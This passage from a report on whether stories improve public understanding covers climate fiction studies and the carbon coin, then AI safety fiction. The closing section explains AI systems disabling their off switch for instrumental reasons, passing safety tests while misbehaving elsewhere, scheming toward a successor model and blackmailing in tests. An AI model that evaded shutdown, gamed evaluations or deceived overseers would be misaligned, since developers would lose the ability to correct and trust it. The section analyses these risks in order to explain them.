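The other two studies used real videos from climate communicators and found less support for using stories. In an online study of 315 Americans, videos with more of a story absorbed viewers much more, but viewers of both kinds volunteered about the same amount of time for climate research. In a US laboratory, 87 people watched six videos and could give away up to a dollar after each one. The structure of the videos had no direct effect on donations. The researchers reported a tiny indirect effect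 (0.021 sd) through a slowing of the heartbeat during stories that ended badly, but one of the estimates behind it had a wide margin of error that included zero.

Morris and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stories "consistently outperformed" factual narratives at encouraging people to act. Only the Danish study, which was small, offers much support for this.

Wong-Parodi and Feygina (2021), in *Engaging people on climate change*, found no such advantage for stories. According to the literature review in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, 438 Americans read either scientific information or an emotional story about warming at the North Pole. In one version of the story, the warming harmed polar animals; in another, it harmed Santa Claus and his reindeer. The stories and the information produced similar emotions and similar behaviour, such as donations and email sign-ups.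 The stories even seemed to weaken people's intentions to cut emissions.

People who reacted with stronger emotions were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. Wong-Parodi and Feygina see this as a promising way to reach conservatives in particular, among whom strong negative emotions were associated with especially large differences in attitudes. However, the researchers did not randomly assign emotions, and the pattern was similar for positive emotions. This looks more like a difference between engaged and bored readers than an effect of sadness.

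A much larger experiment found that a story had a clear advantage over scientific information, but only on average. Byerly, Ferraro and colleagues (2021), in *A story induces greater environmental contributions than scientific information among liberals*, studied 1,239 adults who looked after lawns or gardens in a polluted urban river basin in the United States. The experiment was about nutrients that run off gardens into the water, not climate change. Participants read either scientific information about the damage or a story about a man's death, then bid real money for products that reduce the pollution, such as soil test kits. Those who read the story bid $0.77, or 11%, more.

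Democrats bid $1.17 more after the story than after the scientific information. Republicans bid $1.05 less, although the margin of error for their result just included zero. The difference between the parties was too large to attribute to chance. A campaign that tested its story only on sympathetic readers would therefore greatly overestimate how well the rest of the public would receive it.

The man's death in the story had only a tenuous connection to nutrient pollution. Byerly and colleagues chose it to imitate how environmental campaigns often work. On average, people paid more after reading the story, even though its science was weaker. The other text would surely be the better choice for teaching people about rivers.

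### The carbon coin

All these stories were short, and the researchers chose or wrote them for an experiment. A long novel has room to explain a policy properly, and Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* is the one admirers most often mention. It follows an international agency in Zurich that tries to get the world's governments and banks to act on climate change. Researchers have tested how excerpts affect readers' hope and fear, but not whether readers can explain the novel's policies afterwards.

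The most elaborate of those policies is the carbon coin, which Robinson based on a proposal by the engineer Delton Chen. Central banks create a new digital currency and pay it to anyone who takes carbon out of the air or leaves it in the ground. Unlike a carbon tax, which makes polluting more expensive, the coin makes it profitable not to pollute. The banks also guarantee the coin a minimum value so that investors will want to hold it.

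Suppose that keeping one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air earns one coin, and that a company owns an oilfield where each barrel would bring a profit of $30. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so leaving it in the ground earns 0.43 coins. If a coin is worth *p* dollars, the company does better by leaving the oil alone when

0.43 × *p* > 30,

which means when the coin is worth more than about $70. At $50 the company earns $21.50 a barrel for doing nothing and will keep pumping. At $100 it earns $43 and will stop.

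A reader who understands the coin can repeat this calculation with other numbers. For example, if the profit is $20 a barrel and the coin is worth $40, the company pumps the oil, because leaving it in the ground would earn only $17.20 a barrel. A researcher could ask whether the company would pump at those prices, and compare the answers of people who had read the relevant chapters with those of people who had read a two-page summary. Readers of the novel may remember that the bankers eventually agreed to the coin and still get the question wrong.

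To judge whether the coin is a good policy, a reader also needs to know, among other things, who checks the claims. Robinson's characters recognise that somebody has to certify the carbon, but the certifier must judge whether the oil would otherwise have been extracted, as well as measure the carbon in it. Suppose the company owns 10 million barrels and claims 4.3 million coins for leaving them all in the ground. At $100 a coin, it receives $430 million. If 4 million of those barrels were so deep that nobody would ever have pumped them, the central banks have spent $172 million without preventing any emissions.

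The company has really given up 6 million barrels, or about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With less oil for sale, the price rises, and other producers pump more. If they replace 30% of the missing oil, the world's emissions fall by only 1.8 million tonnes. The central banks have paid $430 million, so each tonne avoided has cost about $238 rather than the advertised $100. An inspection of the oilfield would confirm that all the oil was still there but would not reveal any of this.

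Carbon that earned coins may also be released later, if a forest burns down or a future government decides to pump the oil after all. The rules need to specify who pays the coins back and how long the carbon has to stay where it is.

The reader also needs to know who pays for the coins, since they can seem free when central banks create them instead of raising the money from taxpayers. Humanity emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Paying $100 a tonne to avoid a tenth of it would take $400 billion a year, and avoiding all of it would take $4 trillion, which is more than 3% of world output. The people who receive this money will spend it. Industry can produce more for them to buy if it has spare capacity. Otherwise prices rise, and everybody pays for the coins through more expensive goods. Central banks could hold prices down by raising interest rates, but then people with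 mortgages would pay more.

Inflation also reduces the value of the guarantee that makes investors want the coin. Suppose the central banks guarantee that a coin worth $100 today will gain at least 2% a year. After 20 years it will be worth at least $149. If other prices rise by 3% a year over that time, $149 will buy only what $82 buys now, so investors may lose money in real terms despite the guarantee.

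The coin also affects who gets rich, because the largest payments go to whoever owns the most fossil fuel and can credibly threaten to burn it. Some readers will accept paying these owners to stop them, and others will find it outrageous, but a reader who hasn't noticed it doesn't yet have a considered opinion about the policy.

Mistakes of this kind probably affect support for real policies. *Carbon Pricing and Bounded Reasoning*, an economist's working paper, reports that people make a particular error when they think about a carbon tax with rebates. The economist designed a policy with equivalent effects that did not prompt the error. In a nationally representative US survey, this version was more than 30 percentage points more popular, with most of the difference coming from people who had found the original hard to assess. The study tested a redesigned policy rather than a story, so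 it does not show that a novelist could correct the error. But it suggests that quite a lot of opposition to carbon pricing comes from confusion that a clear enough explanation might reduce.

A novelist could in principle put all this into a story. An auditor might visit the oilfield, discover that 4 million barrels were never worth pumping, and argue with the manager about it. But the reader would have to follow her arithmetic as well as the argument, and it is easy to enjoy an argument in a novel while skipping the numbers.

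### Sulphur in the sky and pumps under the ice

Robinson is at his clearest when explaining a danger. In the opening chapter, extreme heat and humidity settle on northern India, the electricity grid fails, and the generators run out of fuel. About 20 million people die, because sweat cools the body only if it can evaporate, and in very humid air it can't. Bill Gates wrote in 2022, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press, that no other book he had read did a better job of showing how high temperatures can kill people. A reader of that chapter can probably explain why 35°C in a humid city with no power is more dangerous than 40°C in a desert.

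After the heatwave, India sends aircraft to release sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect some sunlight. This is a form of solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way, so the basic idea is sound. The plot also gives India a strong motive to act without waiting for other countries.

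The plot makes the particles' limits less obvious. They don't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so it continues to make the oceans more acidic, and they fall to the ground within a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep flying. Suppose the flights hold temperatures down by half a degree for decades and then a war stops them. That half a degree of warming would then arrive within a few years, instead of the 20 or so it would take at a typical recent rate of 0.25°C a decade, and farmers and cities would have far less time to adapt. A reader can sympathise entirely with India's decision without realising that it commits somebody to continuing the flights for a very long time.

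Robinson's characters also try to slow Antarctica's glaciers. Meltwater collects beneath a glacier and helps it slide towards the sea. If engineers drill through the ice and pump the water out, the glacier may settle onto the rock and slow down, so less ice reaches the sea each year. The mechanism suits a novel because it is easy to picture, and a reader could probably explain it to a friend.

The scale is harder to picture. A glacier 1 kilometre thick and 50 kilometres wide that advanced 2 kilometres a year would deliver 100 cubic kilometres of ice to the sea annually. If pumping halved its speed, it would deliver 50 cubic kilometres less, equivalent to about 46 billion tonnes of water. Raising the world's sea level by a millimetre takes about 360 billion tonnes, so pumping would reduce the present rise of around 4 millimetres a year by about 0.13 millimetres. The case for pumping depends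 largely on whether it could stop a big glacier from speeding up or collapsing later, which glaciologists can't settle by showing that water makes ice slippery.

### Who took up the ideas

The glacier scheme has gone further in the real world than most ideas in novels do. *Kan science fiction rädda klimatet?* ("Can science fiction save the climate?"), a column in a Swedish science magazine (Davour, 2026), retells a story that Robinson told on a visit to Sweden in November 2026. Alex Luebke, an engineer and entrepreneur, read about the pumping in *The Ministry for the Future* and asked the first glaciologist he could find, Sławek Tułaczyk, whether it could work. Tułaczyk said he thought so. The idea in the novel was his own, and Robinson had talked to him before writing it.

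Luebke now runs the Institute for Glacier Stewardship, a non-profit company that is investigating the method and has begun taking measurements on a glacier in Alaska. This account comes from Robinson, who advises the institute and has an obvious interest in the story. But unlike most claims about fiction's influence, it involves named people and an organisation that others can check.

It is also a fairly clear case of influence. Luebke apparently did not know of the idea before he read the novel, and he acted on it afterwards. As with *WarGames* and President Reagan, the story brought an existing idea from specialists to someone with the means to pursue it. Davour describes the novel as an intermediary between people who would not otherwise have met, and considers such concrete results unusual.

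The novel has also succeeded in other ways. Barack Obama recommended it, and the UN invited Robinson to speak at its 2021 climate conference. Two research networks, one founded in Oxford in 2024 and the other in Uppsala in 2026, have named themselves after the ministry. Robinson told the Associated Press that he had spoken at more than 600 events since the book came out. Journalists and climate scientists have also adopted terms from his fiction, such as "the Dithering", his name in the earlier novel *2312* for decades of little climate action.

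All this shows that the book reached influential people and that many of them liked it, but it is poor evidence of public understanding. A network can borrow the book's title without endorsing its policies, and Gates praised the account of the heatwave, not the carbon coin. People who come to hear a novelist talk about climate policy were probably already interested in the subject. The Associated Press also notes that the world remains very far from the kind of international effort the novel describes, though no single novel could reasonably have brought that about.

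Davour suspects that the novel succeeded because it gives readers the feeling that something can be done. Readers can feel that it is worth carrying on without agreeing with the characters' choice of measures, or even believing that the measures would work. This is quite plausible. People who watched Annie's march similarly became more confident that government listens, but learned no more about the law. Luebke became interested enough to go to a glaciologist to find out whether the pumping would work.

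## Who reads climate fiction and how they interpret it

Researchers assigned the climate stories in their experiments, whereas Robinson's admirers chose his novel themselves, as nearly all readers of novels do. Researchers would have to ask readers to find out who chooses climate novels and what they remember of them months or years later.

Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works, most of them novels. He recruited them in September 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to describe the plot in their own words, and he searched Google for parts of their answers to catch anyone who had copied a summary. He also asked a random sample of 205 of the site's American users the same demographic questions.

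| | Readers of climate fiction | Random sample of users |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Concerned about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 72.3% | 57.4% |

The gaps in age and concern are too large to attribute to chance, but the gap in the share of liberals is only barely large enough. Young Americans tend to be more liberal and more worried about the climate, so age may explain some of the differences in politics and concern. The random sample also presumably included people who never read novels.

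Schneider-Mayerson estimated that about 81% of American readers of climate fiction were concerned about climate change, compared with 64% of Americans. He multiplied the national figure by 1.26, the ratio of 72.3 to 57.4. This method can't be quite right, because if 80% of Americans had been concerned, it would have given 101% for readers. Scaling the odds instead gives about 77%. On either estimate, roughly one reader in five was not very concerned.

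The novels may have caused some of the concern, but they are unlikely to have turned many conservatives into liberals, so the political gap is better evidence of self-selection than the concern is. Schneider-Mayerson points out that sceptics can avoid most climate novels because the back cover gives the subject.

Readers also chose these books for reasons other than their subject. About 44% had followed a personal recommendation, and 27% already knew the author's other books. Of the 14 people who answered questions about Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, 12 had bought it partly because they had read her before. Only 2.5% of all readers had read their book for a class.

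### What readers say they learned

Most readers said the books helped them picture something they had known only in the abstract. A lawyer who had read *Flight Behavior*, in which monarch butterflies turn up in Tennessee and die in huge numbers, said that people seldom think about what warming does to insects. A student in Arizona read *The Water Knife*, Paolo Bacigalupi's thriller about drought in the American Southwest, and decided that Phoenix needed to ration its water and stop expanding.

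The student's conclusion is about policy, and he could probably give a reason for it. Other answers show that a book can make someone think harder about climate change without making them understand it. A court clerk in Tennessee said that Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* had made him think on a deeper level. He then explained that the oceans were warming by a degree each year, which would make them 10 degrees warmer in 10 years and must be bad for sea life. In fact the ocean surface has warmed by about one degree since the nineteenth century. Schneider-Mayerson quotes him as an example of a reader who has become aware of slow environmental change. Perhaps he had, but his estimate of its speed was wildly wrong. (He did not say where he got the figure, so the novel may not be to blame.)

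Only 26% of readers said anything positive when asked how the book had made them feel. One reader of a novel about a flood in New York came to think that climate change might be too big a problem to solve. Schneider-Mayerson argues that such feelings discourage action. This was a reasonable worry in 2018, but his survey could not test it, and the later American experiment with frightening fiction did not support it.

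Conservatives mostly kept their existing views. One woman found Antti Tuomainen's *The Healer*, set in a collapsing Helsinki, so exaggerated that it lowered her opinion of politicians who warn about the climate. Another enjoyed Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* but discounted the danger to the butterflies because she knew Kingsolver as a climate campaigner. One exception was a conservative in Washington who hated even discussing his book because he saw its warning signs in daily life.

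### What they did next

Almost half the readers (48.4%) had discussed their book with friends or family. This matters because in a 2016 study, 57% of Americans who were at least moderately interested in global warming said they rarely or never talked about it with people close to them.

The other actions were often small. A teacher in Texas said that *Flight Behavior* had made her reflect on her values and given her some anxiety about climate change. Her family started using recyclable shopping bags right away, but she reported no other climate-related action. A young woman in Louisiana felt almost panicked by *The Water Knife*. She used less water, drove or flew less and ate less meat, but did not start voting on the issue or join a protest. A chemist who had read *The Healer* thought about how to prepare to survive in a world like the book's.

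These readers were willing to change something, but it isn't clear that they knew what would help. In January 2018 Schneider-Mayerson asked 86 readers of *The Water Knife* to rank actions by how effective they were against climate change. Recycling came first by a wide margin, with an average rank of 3.7 out of 11, and flying less came eighth, with 6.4. Yet one return flight across the Atlantic emits more per passenger than one person saves by recycling for several years. The readers did no better than a comparison group of 183 Americans, who gave similar rankings. None of the other surveys came as close to testing understanding.

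### Evidence from readers' own accounts

The Texas teacher is a good source on what she did and when, but a less reliable one on why, because she can't know what she would have done if she hadn't read *Flight Behavior*. Her supermarket might have started charging for plastic bags that month, for example, and that could have changed her behavior. Like the people in the memory experiments, she may also be wrong about what the book taught her.

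Schneider-Mayerson's survey probably overstates how memorable the books are, because the way he recruited readers excluded anyone who had forgotten the plot or given up after 50 pages.

The answers also can't show how common a reaction is, because the 161 people were spread across 19 books, an average of eight or nine readers per book. If two of the 14 readers of *Flight Behavior* had changed their shopping bags, the true share among all its readers could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%, even with a random sample.

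Readers' accounts are good evidence that an interpretation exists. If one reader finishes a novel about climate collapse and starts planning for her own survival, then the novel can be read that way, and showing this doesn't require a control group. A questionnaire with fixed answers would have missed her response unless its designer had anticipated it.

### *The Water Knife*

The study of *The Water Knife* dealt with some of these problems. According to the website Empirical Ecocriticism, it surveyed 86 American readers of the novel and, in parallel, 183 Americans who regularly read fiction. The second group is a better comparison than a random sample because both groups read novels. In Brady's *An Interview with Author and Scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson*, he explains that the second group also saw the book's cover, a description and a blurb, and said whether they were likely to read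 it. Researchers could then compare people who had read the book with people who only said they were likely to.

In the novel, states fighting over water have closed their borders to one another, and refugees from Texas crowd into a collapsing Phoenix. The book is a violent thriller with a cliffhanger at the end of every chapter. Schneider-Mayerson found that it seemed to attract more moderates and conservatives than other climate fiction does, and the obvious explanation is that it drew people who like thrillers.

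To measure awareness of injustice, he asked both groups to picture and describe the people most affected by climate change. This is a good question because it doesn't prompt anyone to credit the novel. After he excluded empty answers and purely physical descriptions, those who had read the book were significantly more likely to recognise that climate change harms some groups more than others.

The evidence that the novel taught them this is moderate at best. People who already care about inequality may be more likely to finish such a book, and people who say they would probably read something don't always read it. Readers who had just answered questions about *The Water Knife* may also have pictured its characters.

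Two of the book's three main characters are climate migrants, and readers of varied backgrounds identified with them. But some readers also became afraid of people like them. A cashier in Pennsylvania, who called himself very liberal, wrote that he wasted water every day without thinking of those who had none. He imagined what they would do to him for an hour's access to his supply, and added, "That thought frightens me." Other readers, including liberals, thought the book had a realistic view of human nature, in which everyone is out for himself and kindness gets people killed. The book contrasts suffering refugees with comfortable elites, and about as many readers felt grateful for their own lives as felt troubled by the inequality.

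Bacigalupi meant the book as a warning to act before things got that bad. Like the readers of *The Jungle* who worried about their meat, these readers took a lesson that the text supports but the author did not intend. Similarly, Robinson meant the heatwave in *The Ministry for the Future* as a brutal shock, but he told the Associated Press that some critics in India called it "disaster porn" and said he should have set it in his own country.

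Schneider-Mayerson worries that novels like *The Water Knife* could build support for leaving climate refugees to suffer, or even for a form of fascism that claims to protect nature. His evidence doesn't show that they do. The cashier felt guilty as well as frightened, and he didn't say that he wanted to close any border. But the worry is plausible. Grist reports an experiment in which both Republicans and Democrats felt colder towards migrants after reading a mock news article about climate migration. The effect of a novel may differ, because it has much more time to make a migrant sympathetic or the desperate crowd around her terrifying.

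### People who avoid bad news

Some people deal with a threat by avoiding information about it. They might skip a documentary about melting ice but still read a novel on the subject, because they expect fiction to be entertaining and can tell themselves that none of it is real. If so, climate fiction could reach people who avoid factual books.

*Approaching climate change through fiction?* (Winkler and Appel, 2025) tested this idea in two German experiments, with 157 and 506 participants. Participants imagined threatening situations, such as riding with a reckless driver, and said whether they would watch the road or try to relax and not look. Their answers gave each of them an avoidance score. They then read the blurbs of five real novels and five real non-fiction books on climate change and related problems, all clearly labelled as fiction or non-fiction, and rated their interest in each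 from 1 to 6.

Overall interest in the books fell as avoidance rose, and it fell more steeply for non-fiction than for novels. In the second experiment, people whose avoidance was one standard deviation below average rated the non-fiction about 0.34 points above the novels, compared with about 0.16 points for people one standard deviation above average. The gap was statistically detectable except among people about 1.4 standard deviations or more above average.

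So fiction puts off fewer of the people who avoid the subject of climate change, but it doesn't attract them. People didn't prefer the novels at any level of avoidance, and Winkler and Appel accept that climate fiction is not a better way to reach those who avoid the subject. The participants may have been unusually interested in facts, since half of those in the second experiment had a university degree.

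The novels' blurbs also described catastrophes, and none of the books was utopian. A reader who fears bad news has little reason to prefer a fictional catastrophe to a sober account of melting glaciers. Because the novels and the non-fiction described different things, the experiments can't separate the effect of the fiction label from the effect of the contents. Researchers could separate them by showing everyone the same blurb and telling half of them that the book is a novel. They would also need to record what people read, because people can easily claim an interest in a serious book they wouldn't read.

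### How often general readers meet the subject

People who would never choose a climate novel might still come across climate change in fiction about something else. In *To Delight and Misinstruct*, Schneider-Mayerson, Walker and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 474 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2014 and 2023. They found climate change in 10.1% of the stories and other environmental problems, such as polluted water or the loss of species, in 15.6%.

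A subscriber who read all of those stories would have read about climate change about once every 11 weeks. At the invented rate of forgetting used earlier, one story's effect would have almost disappeared by the time the next arrived. Most of the stories would probably have had a smaller effect to begin with, because they treated environmental problems as marginal. They rarely held governments, companies or the wealthy responsible, and rarely showed anyone doing anything to help.

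Because *The New Yorker* is a prestigious literary magazine, the count can't show what readers of romances or crime novels encounter. But Rice University reports that climate change was about as common in popular films from the same years. Schneider-Mayerson thinks this suggests an unspoken consensus about how often to include climate change. Two similar percentages are weak evidence for that, since writers and film-makers could have arrived at them for different reasons.

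It is also hard to say whether 10% is too low, because a story set in 1962 has no reason to mention climate change, and neither do most stories about a single evening in a kitchen. It would be more informative to measure the share among stories that are set in the present or future and cover enough time for the weather to matter.

Novels openly about climate change seem to be doing well. In *The state of cli-fi*, Mesure (2026) describes a Climate Fiction Prize, now in its second year, which awarded £10,000 to Helen Phillips's *Hum*, and finds climate novels on the lists for the Booker Prize and the Women's Prize. Some of her evidence is an admittedly unscientific look at the publicists' emails in her inbox. Her findings are compatible with the *New Yorker* count, because publishers can bring out plenty of climate novels for people who want them while everyone else rarely comes across the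 subject.

### Open climate novels and background details

A writer who wants to inform the public can write a novel about climate change or include climate change in a novel about something else.

The first option gives her room to explain a policy as complicated as the carbon coin, which takes several scenes and a character who asks awkward questions. Some of the 19 works in the 2018 survey, including Robinson's *Forty Signs of Rain*, describe possible political responses in detail. Harvard Magazine's *How Stories Help Us Cope with Climate Change* quotes the novelist Genevieve Hilton, who jokes that her climate novel *Fairhaven* is "a bit of propaganda" because she wants readers to finish it and do something.

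Climate fiction can improve understanding even if, as critics complain, its readers already care about the climate. Those readers still have a lot to learn. People can worry about the climate for years and still believe that recycling is the best remedy. They are also willing to read 500 pages on the subject, and they talk to their friends afterwards. A stronger criticism is that many of the books are about collapse. Mesure notes that dystopias still dominated this year's Climate Fiction Prize, and the novelist Manda Scott told her that dystopias are not useful. When governments have already failed in a novel, its author has little reason to explain what they might have done.

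The main argument for background detail is that it can reach more people. Suppose a novel openly about climate change has 20,000 readers, a fifth of whom are not concerned about climate change, and 30% of those 4,000 people, or 1,200, learn from it how some part of the problem works. A bestselling thriller with a million readers, 36% of them unconcerned, would match that if one in 300 of its 360,000 unconcerned readers learned as much. These figures are invented, but popular thrillers sell far more copies than most climate novels, so a small effect per reader could be enough.

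How much readers learn depends on the detail. A detective's remark about the heat teaches them little. They learn more if she can't sell her late mother's house because no insurer will cover it against flooding and buyers can't get a mortgage without insurance. Following her problem shows them how a rising risk can destroy the value of a house that has never flooded, and the plot gives them a reason to remember it.

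Winkler and Appel favour brief mentions of climate change in fiction because they could reach people who avoid the topic. Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues argue that even small choices by a writer can change what readers regard as normal, and cultivation theory would predict the same if enough writers made such choices. But nobody has shown that a brief mention teaches much. Even a whole story about climate action, the one about George's day in the British experiment, had no detectable effect on policy support in its written form. Most of the *New Yorker* stories that include climate change already keep it in the background, and Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues are unhappy with the result.

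A novel can be about climate change without being marketed that way. *The Water Knife* also works as a thriller, and Kingsolver's admirers will read her on almost any subject. Schneider-Mayerson advises writers who want to reach uninterested readers not to market their stories as climate fiction. Publishers could test this cheaply through an online bookshop, by showing half its visitors a blurb for *The Water Knife* that mentions climate change and the other half one that mentions only the murder, then surveying buyers about their politics and their concern about the climate. If the second blurb attracted more people who don't worry about the climate, publishers could survey those buyers again to learn how many finished the book and whether they could explain why Phoenix ran out of water.

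## How accurately stories explain AI safety

Readers of *The Water Knife* can compare its drought with hot summers they have lived through. Few people have watched a company train an AI model, so most readers have little experience to check a novel about AI against, and the memory experiments suggest that they would remember its mistakes as readily as its facts. A frightening story can still be right about how a danger arises. For this report's purposes, a story is accurate if someone who took its plot seriously could explain why a real system might go wrong.

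### A goal stated wrongly

Developers have to give an AI system a goal, but they can seldom specify exactly what they want. The best-known story about this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximiser. In the version retold in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), a stationery company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including every living thing, into paper clips and the means of making them. O'Connell, who was never convinced, calls the thought experiment deliberately absurd.

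The logic is sound, however. Suppose one plan yields 1,000,000 paper clips and harms nobody, while another yields 1,000,001 and poisons a town. A system that ranks plans only by the number of paper clips will choose the second, without any hostility toward the town. Because harm doesn't affect its ranking, it will choose to poison any number of towns for one more paper clip.

Bostrom's story adds almost unlimited power and makes giving a machine a goal look like giving an order. Developers of present-day models instead reward some answers over others during training and hope the model learns what they meant. They may reward the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment, or the model may learn to pursue something other than what they rewarded, which is called inner misalignment.

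*AI Fables*, a 2023 forum post by a fiction writer, asks for short stories that teach ideas about AI safety. To avoid propaganda, the writer prefers stories that explain how AI works to ones that tell readers what to conclude. Tales of djinn and golems already cover outer misalignment, but the writer had no equivalent for inner misalignment. In *Soul Bound*, a web novel quoted in the replies, a singer asks a genie to maximise human happiness and sees cages full of blissful people on drug drips.

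One commenter objected that stories about literal-minded genies now mislead people, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want a particular thing. Another replied that choosing the right wish still matters. The objection is correct about how training works, but someone still has to decide what to reward and can choose badly.

A scene in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) resembles modern AI training more closely than any genie story does. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, describes how a computer called Mike learns what is funny. Two people separately grade batches of jokes for him, and he tries to work out the rule behind their grades. When they disagree, he tends to side with the newer grader, and Yu suggests that he may be telling her what she wants to hear. Readers can see from the scene why rewarding a model for pleasing people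 might teach it to flatter them.

### "Runaround"

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) is about conflicting rules. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, so they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. They later find the robot staggering in circles around the pool.

Speedy has to follow three laws. He may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. He must obey humans unless that would break the first law. He must protect himself unless that would break either of the other two. If the laws were strictly ranked, an order would always outweigh his own safety, and he would walk straight to the pool.

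In Asimov's story, the laws of robotics act more like forces than rules. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) explains that the robot Speedy was expensive, so his makers strengthened the third law, which requires him to protect himself. One of the engineers gave the order casually, so the second law, which requires him to obey, was weak. Something near the pool can damage Speedy, and the danger grows as he approaches.

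Some invented numbers show how this traps him. Say the order pulls him towards the pool with strength *O* wherever he is. The danger starts 100 metres from the pool and increases steadily, until at the edge it pushes him away with strength *S*. At a distance of *d* metres the push is *S* × (1 − *d*/100), so the two forces balance when

*d* = 100 × (1 − *O*/*S*).

If *O* is 6 and *S* is 12, the order and the danger balance 50 metres from the pool. Farther out, the order is stronger and Speedy walks in. Closer up, the danger is stronger and he backs away. He can move freely only along the circle at that distance, so he keeps circling the pool. An ordinary robot with an *S* of 4 would reach the pool, because the order would outweigh the danger all the way there. Speedy would reach it too if the engineers had given the order more urgently, with an *O* of 13.

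One of the engineers finally frees Speedy by walking out into the deadly heat. Because a human is now in danger, the first law outweighs everything else, and Speedy runs to rescue him.

Asimov explains all this very well. Someone who has followed the story can say what would have happened if the robot had been cheaper or the order more urgent. That is a better sign of understanding than anything the experiments on climate fiction measured.

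Developers today also have to balance conflicting aims. If they penalise dangerous answers too heavily, a model will refuse harmless questions about chemistry, but if they penalise them too lightly, it may help someone make a poison. As with Speedy, two sensible adjustments can together produce behaviour that nobody chose.

But Speedy's makers wrote his laws into him, and the engineers can work out what is wrong with him from a conversation. Companies now train a model on huge amounts of text, then adjust it with feedback from people or other AI systems, sometimes guided by a list of principles. Cameron Berg, who directs a non-profit AI research institute, told Nautilus that developers can't solve the problem simply by writing an instruction to be "pro-social". No part of a modern model is labelled *S*, and the strength of *S* depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

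A law in a robot story also applies everywhere, whereas a trained habit may not carry over to new situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on examples of an AI declining to sabotage a rival or protect itself from shutdown. Although the examples closely resembled the test, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values. A reader who knew only "Runaround" would expect the engineers to adjust a law, and would be surprised that adding this reasoning helped so much.

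### Resources and staying switched on

Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If it disables the switch, this rises to 90%. A system whose only goal is to finish the task therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

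In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an email company builds software that suggests wording likely to get the reply the sender wants. In Yu's account, the software gathers computing resources and influence as it tries to protect its own future. Hertling gets the motive right, since the software becomes dangerous without hating people. But it is too good at everything, whereas real models can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one. Yu gives the novel one point out of five for showing uneven abilities.

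The calculation also assumes that disabling the switch has no downside for the system and that training has not taught it to leave switches alone. Whether a real system would disable the switch depends on whether these assumptions hold.

### Good behaviour during tests

Developers test a model before they release it, but a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well afterwards. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls one version of this the King Lear problem. While he is still king, Lear has to decide how much power to give each daughter, and how they treat a king is poor evidence of how they will treat him once he gives up the throne.

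How much a test shows depends on how likely a dangerous model is to fail it. Suppose one model in ten would do serious harm if it had the chance. If these dangerous models fail the tests 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If they can recognise a test and fail only 5% of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 9.5%.

*King Lear* accurately shows how rewarding declarations of love can encourage false ones, but the two daughters who flatter Lear know that they are lying. Science fiction about AI usually depicts deliberate deception too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an AI called Agent-4 is designing its own successor and becomes more careful "so as not to vindicate the worriers". *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites this passage as the source of a test question for real models, which asks whether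 an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

A model can pass tests and misbehave elsewhere without scheming to do so. After training on similar situations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did. Anthropic's explanation is that what the model had learned did not carry over to those situations. A reader who has learned from fiction to look for a schemer could easily miss this less dramatic problem.

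### Races and rules

In Karl Olsberg's novel *Virtua*, a psychologist called Daniel joins a technology company racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. One reader who commented on *VIRTUA*, Olsberg's announcement of the book, particularly liked how the race gradually leads the head of the project to cut back on safety.

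Suppose two companies can each spend six months on safety tests or skip them. If they make the same choice, they share a market worth 100. If only one skips the tests, it takes the whole market. Each untested release also costs both companies 20 on average, because accidents turn the public against AI.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A loses 20, B gets 80 |
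| A skips | A gets 80, B loses 20 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Whatever B does, A is 30 better off if it skips the tests, and the same is true of B. So both skip them and get 10 each instead of the 50 each they would get by testing. This can happen even if neither company is wicked or foolish. Olsberg's plot also has a devastating hacker attack and a missing head of safety, but the race would be dangerous without them.

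A fine of more than 30 for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice for both companies. This is one of the most useful things regulation could do, if inspectors can tell whether a company has really tested its model and the law covers both companies. If B is in another country, A's government may not be able to fine it.

Fiction more often shows an outright ban. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, people destroyed all thinking machines in a holy war that has since become a legend. According to a saying quoted by Harper's (2024), the men who used machines to enslave others were to blame, which is a reasonable concern about who controls AI. The war makes the ban dramatic, but it happened so long before the main story that readers don't learn how anyone could enforce one.

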